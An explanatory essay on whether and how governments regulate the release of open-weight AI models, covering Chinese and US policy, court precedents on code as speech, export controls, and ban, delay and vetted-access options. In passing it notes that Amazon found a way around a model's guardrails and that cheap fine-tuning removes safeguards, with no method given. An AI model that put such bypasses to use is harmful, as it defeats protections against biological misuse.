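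China may soon regulate model releases directly. In July 2026, The Decoder's *China eyes export curbs on its top AI models* relayed a Reuters report that the Ministry of Commerce had held talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including open ones. Under a tiered system that an expert panel proposed in May, basic open-source tools would need only registration, while advanced technology would need a security review. Developers could offer the most sensitive models only within China, or could not publish them at all.

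That would amount to a capability threshold for open weights, enforced by the one government with full power over these companies. The aim seems to be protecting Chinese technology rather than preventing misuse abroad, but the most capable weights would stay private either way. It has not happened yet, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model in Raschka's comparison, on 4 November.

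### Did the White House exempt Chinese models from testing?

In August 2026, several news outlets reported that Chinese open-weight models would not face testing under the White House's new AI safety framework. The reports are probably accurate but easy to misread.

The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that officials told leading American AI companies at a closed meeting on 4 August that Chinese open-weight models would be exempt from US tests. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that American open models were exempt too. Only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities were expected to be tested. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, also reported an exemption for open models.

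The accounts agree, but the first two rely on unnamed people. The White House had no immediate comment, according to NDTV Profit's *China's Open-Weight Models Will Be Spared US Safety Tests*, and it had not published the framework. Open models could still face review later if their capabilities jump, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relays American press reports.

The programme was voluntary for everyone, so Chinese developers were not "spared" a duty. The reported trigger was skill at hacking, not biology. The White House could have asked Moonshot for early access to a model but had no obvious way to insist. American officials can test any open model once it is public, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

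The exemption gives up time to test open models before release. According to Xinhua, the president's June order allows the government access to a model during the 30 days before its release. For an open-weight model, that is the last period in which a bad test result could keep the weights private. The loss is greater for American open models than for Chinese ones, because the government could have put pressure on the American developers.

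### The Open-Source AI Leadership Act

Representative Gabe Evans, a Republican, introduced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on 27 August 2026. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152* (2026) says the bill is meant to support the adoption and use of American open models. A House subcommittee passed it on 1 September, but it will lapse on 3 January unless Congress enacts it first.

*Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026) summarises what the bill would do about Chinese models. The Department of Commerce would assess leading models from "foreign adversary" countries for censorship, weak safeguards against misuse, risks to personal data and supply chains, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. It would publish its findings and compare the models' cost, adoption and performance with those of American open models.

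The summary mentions no ban and no duty for Chinese developers. The bill would work by informing American customers, which avoids the problem of enforcement abroad. It would also give the government an ongoing reason to test foreign open models for biological risk, although publishing the details of a bad result would be unwise.

*GT Voice*, a commentary in China's state-run *Global Times*, criticizes the bill for "blatant double standards". The complaint has some merit. By the sponsor's description, Commerce would assess the risks of foreign models but mainly promote American ones, even though an American open model with the same biological capabilities would be just as easy to misuse.

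### Procurement bans and pressure on customers

A government can always decide what it buys. The Department of Homeland Security has ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. The order, which took effect on 24 July 2026 and became public in October, also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's models. The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) explains that many federal contractors must now make a reasonable search for such products, including among their subcontractors, and report any they find within three business days.

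This is one of the few American measures that also cover modified copies of a model. It makes contractors, who risk losing their contracts, responsible for tracing those copies. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that parallel orders from the Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence define the banned products differently, and that the civilian order is broader.

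But the order has little to do with capability. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* reports that DHS was worried about data reaching servers in China and about security flaws in the models. An agency that ran the weights on its own isolated servers would avoid the first problem, but the ban would still apply to it. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer named and that private companies and individuals can still use its models.

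Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the House committees want to go further by banning all Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The administration has also discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, though it is unclear whether the idea has much support.

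Pressure of this kind already seems to affect businesses. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", although its new owner, SpaceX, had its own reason to want a change because it develops the rival Grok models. Airbnb told Reuters that it uses only a few Chinese models, all through approved American hosts. Neither company was likely to misuse a model for biological harm, and the threat of losing a federal contract would not deter someone planning an attack.

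A general ban on using Chinese open models would raise harder questions. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how the ban would apply to an American company running a model on its own servers, or to a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved. It also notes that Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate the July break-in after hosted models blocked the work.

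### Hosts, chips and sanctions

A country can regulate the use of foreign models without reaching their developers by placing duties on the domestic companies that host them. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* notes that American cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft can offer Chinese models. If American law required these hosts to test the models they run and watch for misuse, it would cover Airbnb's use of Qwen regardless of what Alibaba did, but it would not cover anyone who runs the model at home.

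The Manhattan Institute would rather replace the Chinese models with American ones. American laboratories would get antitrust protection when they cooperate on security, and in return would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. That would move many ordinary users to models whose developers American regulators can reach, but the Chinese weights would still be available to everyone else.

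Sanctions are another possibility. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* describes a bill that would have the government identify companies that improperly copy American models through distillation, and consider blacklisting or sanctioning them. But the bill would apply based on how a developer obtained a capability, not how dangerous the capability is. The Commerce Department's blacklist restricts what Americans may sell to a company, so it would not cover downloading the company's model for free. Emergency economic sanctions can cover more kinds of dealings, but the statute behind them exempts "informational materials", and no court seems to have decided whether model weights qualify.

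Chips provide the strongest leverage, because Chinese developers need them to build their next models. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 American AI chips to Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues, but none had shipped. Nvidia has since halted shipments of its H200 chips to China. On 16 November the department also moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in other countries.

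In principle, the United States could license chips only to developers that test their models before publishing the weights. There is no sign that it has done so, and Congress is moving towards a stricter policy. According to Lau and colleagues, the latest version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently end Chinese purchases of top-end chips, leaving no licences to attach conditions to. The ban might still reduce the risk from open weights by slowing Chinese progress, but Chinese developers would decide for themselves how to release the models they did train.

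### Agreements between governments

An agreement in which each government regulated its own developers would avoid most of these problems. In September 2026, after President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios. Neither creates duties for developers, and no agreement on open weights appears to have followed by early December.

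The channel could still be useful. If American testers found that a new Chinese open-weight model had a dangerous biological capability, they could tell Beijing privately. Chinese officials could then press the developer to take down its download page, warn hosts in China and hold back the next version. None of that would recover the copies already downloaded, so a warning would help far more if both governments had agreed to test models before release.

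One part of such an agreement would be easier to verify for open-weight models than for closed ones. If both countries promised not to publish models above a certain score on an agreed test, each could download the other's releases and run the test itself, without inspectors. A violation would be obvious within days, but by then the weights would already be public. Testing before release would require more trust, because each country would have to rely on the other's testers or let foreign experts examine unreleased models.

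Both governments have reasons to hesitate about limiting open release. Cheap open models help Chinese companies win customers abroad, and the House committees describe this as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on China. American officials want more American open models to compete with the Chinese ones. A narrow agreement on biological capabilities seems more realistic than a general limit on open release, since neither country gains from helping strangers make a pathogen that could spread to its own population.

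## May a government forbid the release of weights above a threshold, and should it?

An American court would probably let the government stop the release of a particular model if strong evidence showed that it could help someone cause mass deaths. A ban on publishing the weights of any model above a compute threshold would be much harder to defend. No court appears to have ruled on either, so lawyers argue from older cases about encryption software and a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb. Whether a ban would be wise depends mostly on how much a model adds to what people can already download.

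### Are weights speech?

The US First Amendment protects speech, and courts have extended that protection to some computer code. In the 1990s, two academics sued the government because it treated strong encryption software much like a weapon and required an export licence to post it online.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program as source code, the form in which programmers write and read software. In 1999, a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for him, two to one. It held that programmers use source code to express ideas, and that the government's licensing rules were a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. It found the rules unconstitutional because they gave officials too much discretion and applicants no prompt access to a court. The full court then withdrew that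 opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place, so *Bernstein* is not a binding precedent.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) concerned Peter Junger, an Ohio law professor who wanted to post encryption programs for a course he taught. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The judges added that code also makes computers do things, and that the government has more freedom to regulate what code does than what it expresses.

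The argument for treating weights the same way is that researchers publish them so that others can study, check and build on their work. It also doesn't matter that people can't easily read them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court in New York remarked that a novel written entirely in ones and zeros would have the same protection as one in English.

The counterargument is that somebody could decode that novel and find what its author meant to say, but nobody, including the developer, can do this with 100 billion weights, because a training procedure set them automatically. The court in *Junger* protected code because programmers use it to communicate, and weights seem more like a machine than a message. Even a model's answers may not count as speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida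 declined to hold that they do.

The most likely outcome is probably a compromise like the one in *Corley*. The court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech, but still upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the program did.

### What a court would ask of a capability threshold

A law that restricts speech because of what it communicates must be the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling aim, and few laws pass that test. A law aimed at what a file does faces an easier test. It must serve an important aim without restricting much more speech than necessary. Preventing mass deaths is a good enough aim for either test, so the dispute would be about whether the threshold serves that aim without restricting too much speech.

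A compute threshold would probably face the easier test because it has nothing to do with content. But it fits the danger poorly, since it covers large, weak models and misses small, capable ones. A capability threshold fits better but might face the harder test, because the government objects to the dangerous information a chatbot can give people. The encryption and DVD programs worked when a computer ran them, whether or not anyone understood them. A chatbot is more like a manual, because its laboratory advice does nothing until a person reads it and acts on it.

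A biological design tool is closer to the DVD program, because its output is a sequence that a machine can build. A ban on releasing dangerous design tools might therefore be easier to defend than one on chatbots with similar biological skill, although the thresholds in force don't cover design tools.

American law restricts even actual weapons manuals only narrowly. A federal statute makes it a crime to distribute instructions for weapons of mass destruction only if the distributor intends them to be used in a violent crime or knows that the recipient intends to use them in one. A developer that publishes weights for general use has neither that intent nor that knowledge.

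Procedure would matter as much as the threshold. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court itself to keep a film off the screen, and prove its case there. Courts have since relaxed these rules for permits that don't depend on content, but they still require clear standards. A licensing law for weights would be most likely to survive a challenge if it had a published test, a short deadline and a fast route to a judge, and least likely if an official could withhold approval for as long as any doubt remained.

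Courts defer more to the government on national security. In January 2025, the Supreme Court applied the easier test and upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market.

### The hydrogen bomb article

The closest precedent on dangerous technical knowledge is *United States v. The Progressive*. In 1979, the magazine planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced it together from public sources and interviews. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats nuclear weapon designs as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of them.

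Judge Robert Warren blocked publication. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner. He reasoned that wrongly allowing publication could lead to nuclear war, while wrongly blocking it would restrict the press. Six months later, while an appeal was pending, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from another amateur with much of the same information. The government dropped the case and the magazine published the article.

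The case shows that a judge may stop a publication when the possible harm is enormous and irreversible, even if the evidence is uncertain. But the ruling was only a trial court's preliminary order, and no higher court reviewed it. Warren was also applying a specific statute to a specific article. Congress has passed nothing like the Atomic Energy Act for biological knowledge, and a ban on releasing weights above a threshold would cover models that no judge had examined.

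How the case ended matters more for open weights. Once someone else had published the information, the order had no purpose. The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar result in 1991 over *Spycatcher*, a British intelligence officer's memoir. It accepted an early ban on newspaper reports about the book, but held that Britain could not justify keeping it after the book had come out in the United States. Under either precedent, a government would struggle to suppress an open-weight model if people could already download one just as capable.

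The fact that a release can't be undone can also help the government in court. In 2016, an appeals court refused to let the company Defense Distributed post files for 3D-printed guns while its lawsuit continued, partly because the files would stay online permanently even if the government eventually won. A judge could apply the same reasoning to model weights.

### Export controls and published material

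The US Commerce Department's export regulations do not apply to most unclassified software and technology that the owner has "published", which includes posting it on a website open to everyone, even though people abroad can then download it. A company may therefore need a licence to send a file to one foreign customer but not to post the same file publicly. Requiring a licence to publish would raise the free speech problems in *Bernstein*, and it makes little sense to license the export of something foreigners can already read.

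The department can narrow this exemption. In 2020, it kept control over certain files for 3D-printed guns even when people post them online. It could try to write a similar exception for weights above a threshold, and someone would almost certainly challenge the exception in court.

The Biden administration chose not to forbid the release of weights in its AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which was the first to control their export. The rule covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted published weights and closed models less capable than the best open ones. The Commerce Department judged that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks at the time. In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), and it has not enforced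 the rule.

### The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Trump administration went further on 12 June 2026, when it used export controls against two hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

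Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why the letter was legally new. The department had not previously treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or code, as a controlled item. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the customer never receives the software. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it may not have that power yet. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

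The department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to strengthen its work on security risks, cooperate on future releases and report malicious activity, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

The immediate trigger for the export control was a failed safeguard, although the episode is often described as control by capability. Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, and Fable has extra guardrails for public use. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government acted after Amazon said it had found a way around those guardrails. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. An open-weight model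 with the same skills would always fail a test of whether its guardrails can be bypassed, because users can remove them.

Anthropic could comply within hours because it ran the models on servers it controlled. Its later promises to add safeguards and report misuse also depend on that control. A letter could affect an open-weight model only if it arrived before the weights were public. Even then, the developer could argue that posting the weights counts as publication and is therefore exempt, and no court seems to have decided that question.

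The government also never published a standard that another company could check its own model against. S&P Global (2026) reported that the official in charge of export controls told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the decision or needed to. Mayer Brown suggests a better method, in which the department would identify the technical features that concern it and list them in a public control category. Developers would then have an actual threshold, and a court could review it.

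### What has changed since 2024

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government against restricting open weights. It thought the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence about open models and be ready to act.

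Closed models soon began to reach the capability levels that worried their developers. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons (Adler, 2025, *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?*). OpenAI took the same precautionary view of GPT-5 that August. By January 2026, anyone could download Kimi K2.5, which scored almost as well as GPT-5 on Epoch AI's general index. That score makes it harder to assume that open models are too weak to matter, though it doesn't measure biological skill.

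The evidence on actual harm has changed less. The randomised trial published in February 2026 found no significant benefit to novices who used chatbots for laboratory work, and nobody has run a comparable trial on the newest models. The government has followed only part of the NTIA's advice. It has not restricted open weights, and CAISI tests some open-weight models after release, but the White House reportedly exempted such models from its voluntary pre-release tests.

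### The case for restriction

The argument for forbidding a release needs four premises:

1. Nobody can undo the release.
2. The model adds materially to what an attacker could already do.
3. Milder measures would not prevent the harm.
4. A similar model will not soon appear openly anyway.

**Nobody can undo a release of weights.** The main industry letter in favour of open weights, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), acknowledges "real and distinct risks" because developers lose control of released weights. Its signatories, initially 25 companies and groups, object that closed models are not inherently safe either, since people can breach or misuse them and outsiders may not notice when they fail. The Fable guardrails are an example. But Anthropic could take Fable offline, add a safeguard and restore the service within three weeks, which an open-weight developer could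 not do. A thief could release a closed model's weights just as permanently, but that may never happen. Irreversibility is a good reason to be careful, but it doesn't justify a ban by itself, because a harmless model would never need to be recalled.

**The model adds materially to what an attacker could already do.** Researchers call this marginal risk, the difference between the risk with the release and the risk without it. It excludes anything an attacker could already do with a search engine, a textbook or an existing model. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues found that most studies of misuse did not measure this difference. BSA, the Business Software Alliance, argued to the NTIA in 2024 that many of the risks come from AI models in general, not open ones in particular.

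Advocates of restriction can reply that a small increase in the chance of a catastrophe is still a large harm. Suppose a release raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people by 0.1 percentage points. The expected toll is

0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 deaths a year

If the increase is a hundredth as large, the toll is 10 deaths a year, and the model's benefits to medicine could easily outweigh it. Nobody can yet measure an increase of either size, so both sides rely on judgement. A government that waits for proof might never act in time, but the mere possibility of harm could be grounds to ban almost any capable model.

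The marginal risk also depends on whether a model helps defenders more than attackers. The letter's signatories believe that open models help defenders more, and Hugging Face's use of a Chinese open model against the July break-in supports this view. In a statement on Anthropic's website, Dario Amodei replies that biology may be different, because an attacker might be able to use a sufficiently capable model quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years even when it goes well, as with the Covid-19 vaccines. He seems right that the Hugging Face example doesn't transfer to biology, since vaccinating a population takes far longer than sending a software fix to millions of computers, which a company can do overnight.

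**Milder measures would not prevent the harm.** Governments have not tried most of the alternatives. They could require data filtering before release, screen DNA orders, or regulate the businesses that deploy models. BSA's *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (2026) recommends that laws "tie responsibility to conduct, not release", because what matters is how an organisation uses and governs a model. That approach works well for a bank or a hospital, but it does much less to stop a person planning an attack, whose conduct is already a serious crime.

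Gomes adds that restricting downloads addresses only one way to get a model without safeguards. The cheap fine-tuning attack by Qi and colleagues worked on both an open model and a closed one, which they reached through the developer's own fine-tuning service. But a company that offers such a service can inspect the training data, close the account or withdraw the service.

In a Washington Examiner opinion article, *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026), the researcher Burak Oktenli argues that users will modify an open model so fast that a government test could be out of date within days and still make the model look officially approved. He would instead test the systems people run, with their tools and permissions. This is a good objection to testing only the model as released, but in a worst-case evaluation, testers try to anticipate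 those modifications. His alternative also requires a regulator to find the system, which is easy with a company's product and nearly impossible with a copy on a home computer.

A government therefore has to decide for each model whether milder measures are enough. If a model stays weak at biology after a well-funded team has tried to retrain it, a ban adds no protection. If the team restores a dangerous skill, DNA screening may be the only important safeguard left, and screening is weakest for unfamiliar designs.

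**No one else will soon release a similar model openly.** This is the hardest premise for any single country to establish. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by three to seven months, and many of the best come from China. Adler notes that DeepSeek roughly matched OpenAI's o1 four months after OpenAI previewed it. In the example above, if a foreign laboratory published an equally capable model four months later, a permanent ban would prevent about 333 expected deaths in total, instead of 1,000 every year.

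Gomes thinks restriction could make matters worse. If people lose access to open models and have no supervised alternative, he expects them to use informal channels, depend on foreign cloud companies, or move to providers outside Western regulation, which he calls displacement. Much of his evidence is indirect. He cites the smuggling of at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips to show that buyers evade controls, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Neither example shows that banning the release of one dangerous model would increase the number of dangerous models in circulation.

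The reply to the inevitability argument is that somebody has to publish first. If each developer releases a model because another soon will, that reasoning helps make the release inevitable. A leading laboratory's weights also give weaker competitors a model to copy and build on. And four months could be valuable if governments used the time to prepare. But the reply is much stronger if other countries apply the same limit. Amodei says testing must be global to be effective, and he thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest.

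All four premises are most likely to hold for a model that is clearly ahead of every open model at a dangerous skill, and that keeps the skill when testers assume a capable adversary. They rarely hold just because a model is large. This favours deciding model by model over banning releases above a fixed compute threshold, and American courts would probably accept that approach too.

### What the companies and trade groups want

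None of the main companies publicly asks for a general ban on open weights. They disagree mostly about mandatory testing and what should happen when a model fails.

Nvidia's letter of 24 July 2026 asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to give start-ups and researchers more computing power. It argues that open weights lower costs, increase competition and let customers control their own data. It says little about what to do if a model turns out to be dangerous. More than 270 organisations eventually signed, according to Microsoft. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined late, leaving Anthropic the only frontier laboratory to decline.

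In his statement responding to the letter, Amodei wrote that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also opposes stopping American businesses from using Chinese models, because businesses are unlikely to be planning attacks. He wants mandatory tests for "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed", along with stricter chip controls and action against large-scale distillation.

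Those tests could still prevent some releases. In a June statement reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair statutory process. If that power covers publishing weights, Anthropic would let the government forbid an individual release even though it rejects a ban on open-weight models as a category. These positions are consistent, but their effect on open models depends on the threshold for "sufficiently capable", which Amodei doesn't specify.

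OpenAI signed the letter and also wants mandatory national rules based on capability. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, argues in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that these rules should apply to the handful of well-resourced laboratories with the most capable models, and should not "become open-weights policy by another name". He notes that most open models compete on cost, control and speed rather than at the frontier. But a rule limited to the frontier would miss a weaker open model that is dangerous because nobody supervises its use.

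Critics see commercial motives in the closed laboratories' concern. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic uses fear to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) also says that closed laboratories stand to benefit from scrutiny of open models. The other side has interests too, since Nvidia sells chips to companies and people who run open models, and many other signatories would pay less for AI if open models stayed available. Neither side's motives show whether a particular model is dangerous, which is a good reason to have someone independent of both sides test it.

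BSA, which represents business software companies, again urged lawmakers in early December to preserve access to open-weight models, according to *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026). Those companies build products on both open and closed models. In August, BSA asked the government to keep its purchasing neutral between the two and to publish guidance on checking where an open model came from and whether anyone has tampered with it.

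### Ban, delay, vetted access or safe harbour

| Measure | What it protects | What it costs | Main legal risk in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on release | Keeps a dangerous model off the internet for as long as no equivalent appears | Research, competition and local use of the model | A prior restraint with no end date |
| Delay | Time to test the model and prepare defences | A few months of its benefits | Smaller, if the period is short and fixed |
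| Vetted access | Most of the model's value to approved users | Fairness to everyone else; leaks if users receive the weights | Unclear criteria for approval |
| Safe harbour | Regular open releases, after a risk evaluation | Less competition where laboratories cooperate | Small, because it is voluntary |

A ban has the largest drawbacks because it affects every legitimate user. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese open models would be a "big problem for doing research". Poorer countries would also lose a great deal. Gomes cites a 2024 study that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which had graphics chips suited to AI. Elsewhere, a downloaded model may be the only capable one an institution can run on its own machines.

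A delay can achieve much of what a ban does. In the earlier example, an equivalent model appears after four months whatever the government decides, so a ban prevents about 333 expected deaths. A 90-day delay prevents about 247, roughly three-quarters as many, and legitimate users still get the model. If other countries also held back their most dangerous models, a ban would have a much larger advantage over the delay. The delay also has to be used to prepare defenses, and three months may be enough to fix software or warn DNA sellers, but not to develop a vaccine.

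The government tried vetted access in June, when it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners. The National (2026) quotes OpenAI calling this a "short-term step" towards wider release, and Gold reports that the company did not want it to become the long-term default. OpenAI could later open the hosted model to more users and still control it, but approved users who received weights could leak them. The government would also have to explain its choices, since a scientist it refused could reasonably ask why others were approved and she was not.

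The Manhattan Institute proposes a safe harbour that would give laboratories antitrust protection in return for regular open releases, but would not shield them from lawsuits over harm done with their models. Gupta, Fuller and Speer, who wrote the proposal, argue that developers are driven to Chinese models because American open releases are currently one-off events that nobody can plan around.

Each release depends on a risk evaluation, so the proposal still needs a threshold for passing. A laboratory that had promised regular releases would also have a reason to want lenient evaluators. And the scheme would not restrain companies that never asked for antitrust protection, including the foreign developers the scheme is meant to compete with.

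A government can combine these measures by matching the degree of openness to the evidence about each model. Özcan and colleagues call this tiered release, and it resembles the green, yellow and red zones that Tse and colleagues proposed for open-weight models. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to set the risk levels and testing methods, because formal international standards take too long. They point to the "safety case" that the UK's AISI uses, in which a developer makes specific claims about a model's safety and supports them with arguments and evidence.

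Under their proposal, a developer could release an advanced model's weights only with credible evidence that its risks can be effectively reduced. That is sensible for an irreversible decision, but it could keep a useful model private merely because tests are poor at proving safety. It is also hard to reconcile with *Freedman*, which puts the burden of proof on the government. An American version would be legally safer if the developer had to submit the model for testing and wait a fixed period, and could then publish unless the government persuaded a judge that the model was dangerous.
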